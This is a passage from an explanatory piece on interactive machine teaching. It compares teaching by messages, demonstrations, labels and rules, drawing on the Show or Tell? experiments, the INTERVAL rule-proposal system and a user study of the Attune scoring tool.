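In the first experiment, which 208 pairs completed, learners who received messages knew more than those who watched, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who watched tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. The number of possible rules helps to explain why. Eight kinds of object, each good or bad, allow 2⁸ = 256 rules. Seeing the value of one kind eliminates half of the remaining rules, so a learner who has seen five kinds still has eight to choose from, whereas a message such as "filled pink and hollow blue" leaves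 only one.

Teachers who gave demonstrations also made little effort to choose informative examples. In 75% of their replays, they just collected the highest possible score. People who label comments also tend to make little effort to choose informative ones, which is why active learning selects the comments for them.

The second experiment hid the colours, shapes and fillings from some of the teachers, who still saw which objects were good. They could no longer write "blue" or "hollow", and had to identify objects by their position on the screen, such as the two at the top left. Their messages became much less useful. Demonstrations worked as well as before, because a teacher can collect a good object without knowing what makes it good.

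An earlier version of the game shows how large this effect can be. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, used objects worth between −10 and 10 points and recorded the learners' average scores:

| | Teacher sees the same features as the learner | Teacher sees only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages without a shared view of the features were no better than no teaching.

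The creator can't always name what she wants to remove. If it's threats, she and the language model both have a word for the feature, so a one-sentence instruction is enough. With sneers, she is more like the teacher who sees only the values. She knows which ones she wants gone but can't name what they have in common, so she should label some. A tool that accepts only instructions or only labels will fail her part of the time.

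The second experiment also helps explain why labelling felt so easy. With the harder rule, people who taught by demonstration thought the game was easy, but their learners thought it was hard. A teacher who only gives examples leaves the learner to work out the rule, just as a creator who labels comments leaves that to the algorithm.

These learners were people who knew that their partner was trying to teach them. A naive Bayes classifier doesn't account for a teacher's intent, so labels may teach it less than demonstrations taught them. The rules were also exact, with three two-valued features, while people don't agree on exactly what counts as an insult. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a partly similar result with simulated learners. Demonstration did better on easy tasks, and language became relatively more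 effective as the tasks got harder.

### Dividing limited time between rules and labels

Some systems ask people about both examples and rules, and choose which to ask about next. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, studied how best to use an expert's time when the expert can give only a fixed number of answers. Their system, INTERVAL, starts with 20 labelled texts per category. It asks the expert to label a text that its current model is unsure about. It then looks for a rule that would give that text the same label and cover at least 100 others, and asks the expert to accept or reject the rule.

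In one example, the expert gives the label "world news" to a story that quotes the Indian prime minister. The system then proposes labeling every story that contains "prime minister" as world news, and the expert accepts. The expert rejects the same rule for "international" because that word also appears in business stories. Rules can also use a language model's description of a text. For instance, a rule can mark a review as negative if the model completes "Overall, the experience is" with "terrible". As in Ruler, the accepted rules only produce labels for a classifier to learn from.

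The researchers tested this on six tasks, such as finding spam in YouTube comments and sorting news by topic. The table gives the average macro-F1.

| What the expert provides | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the first labels | 68.0 |
| 100 more labels | 76.1 |
| Rules written in advance by experts | 76.8 |
| 50 labels and 50 verdicts on proposed rules | 82.8 |

Labels beat the prewritten rules on three of the tasks and lost on the other three, so neither is better in general. The combination beat both on all six. With ten answers in total, it matched the results of 100 labels, because each accepted rule labels at least 100 texts.

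Judging a rule takes longer than labelling a text. Karamanolakis and colleagues calculated how much longer it could take before labelling alone became the better use of the time. On average, the limit was about five times as long, ranging from twice as long for sorting questions to nine times as long for reviews of restaurants and other businesses. If the creator needs five seconds to label a comment, she could spend about 26 seconds judging each proposed rule and still do better than by labelling alone. Asking about five rules per comment instead of one slightly lowered the average score.

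All these answers came from a simulated expert. It had the correct label for every text, and it accepted a rule if the rule correctly labeled a large enough share of the texts it covered. A person would have to guess that share from memory or from a few examples. The researchers used a simulation because real experts would have cost too much. Their result shows how much good answers about rules help, but not whether people can give them.

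Still, having the tool propose rules would suit the creator. Deciding whether a rule sounds right is easier than inventing one, and in the older studies of judgment, many people could pick out their own policy even though they described it badly. After she removes a comment, the tool might ask, "Remove everything that mocks someone's spelling?" Her answer would give the tool far more information than one label, and if she says no, she also learns something about what she wants.

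### What experts did when they had every form at once

The eight experts who tried Attune, the scoring system from Chopra and colleagues, included an emergency surgeon, a property lawyer and three teaching assistants. Each spent 35 to 40 minutes on one task, such as grading the severity of injuries or looking for warning signs in leases. The system had already proposed scores, criteria and rules when they began. Their use of the main controls varied:

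| Control | Use |
|---|---|
| Giving records their own score, to check the system against | 3 to 8 records each |
| Adding criteria | 1 or 2 each, by five people |
| Deleting criteria | 1 to 3 each, by five people |
| Reading the scoring rules | All eight, at least once |
| Asking for changes in the chat | All eight, 1 to 3 times each |
| Setting how many records should get each score | Four people |

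Participants changed the criteria mostly during a first check and rarely went back to them. The surgeon added age, because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. The lawyer deleted a criterion about indemnity clauses that applied to only one lease. After this check, participants spent most of their time on other controls. They dragged a record to a new score to show the system something, and used the chat when a change involved many records or a complicated rule. The chat presented a plan before it changed any scores, and two participants said this made its edits feel predictable or transparent.

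This seems to count against concepts, which are the closest thing to Attune's criteria, although the experts kept using the criteria after the first check. All eight clicked on them to see which scores the matching records had received. That was how one teaching assistant discovered that essays about the harm done by computers were getting a 7, while essays about the benefits were getting an 8. Participants rated criteria and rules as the most helpful features. They seem to have used the criteria mainly to see what the system was doing, and other controls to change it.

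The tool may be part of the reason. Participants could add or delete a criterion but could not edit its definition, and they often wanted to. One spent time trying to work out what the system counted as a "relevant example", and several deleted criteria and added them again with new definitions. Participants might have returned to their criteria more often if they could have reworded them.

Participants' confidence in the criteria also rested partly on weak evidence. When they added a criterion and the system found no record that met it, they took this as a sign that the original list was complete. They may have been right, but the language model could also have failed to recognise the new criterion, and they would have had to read some records to find out. Chopra and colleagues warn that the criteria come from the reasons a language model gives for its comparisons, and those reasons may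 not be what caused its verdicts.

The user study had no comparison group, but a separate test without users compared Attune with a prompt improved by an automatic method. Both received the same feedback, which was either a set of written scoring rules or one correctly scored example for each possible score. The table shows how often each gave exactly the right score.

| | No feedback | Examples | Written rules |
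|---|---|---|---|
| Injured patients: prompt | 36% | 46% | 78% |
| Injured patients: Attune | 60% | 63% | 86% |
| Student essays: prompt | 12% | 31% | 41% |
| Student essays: Attune | 18% | 43% | 58% |
| Product searches: prompt | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Product searches: Attune | 56% | 57% | 62% |

Attune did better in every pairing. Both systems gained more from rules than from examples, which fits the experiments on telling and showing. But the comparison strongly favored the rules, which came from the datasets' own scoring guidelines, while there were only three to six examples. The researchers also matched the rules to Attune's criteria by hand, which an untrained user would have to do alone.

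The experts disagreed about how criteria should combine. The surgeon wanted nested conditions, because altered consciousness means something different after an overdose than after an accident. One of the teaching assistants found Attune's rules unnatural for essays and, without being offered the option, wanted a weighted sum that added two points for reflecting on personal experience and subtracted one for each grammatical mistake.
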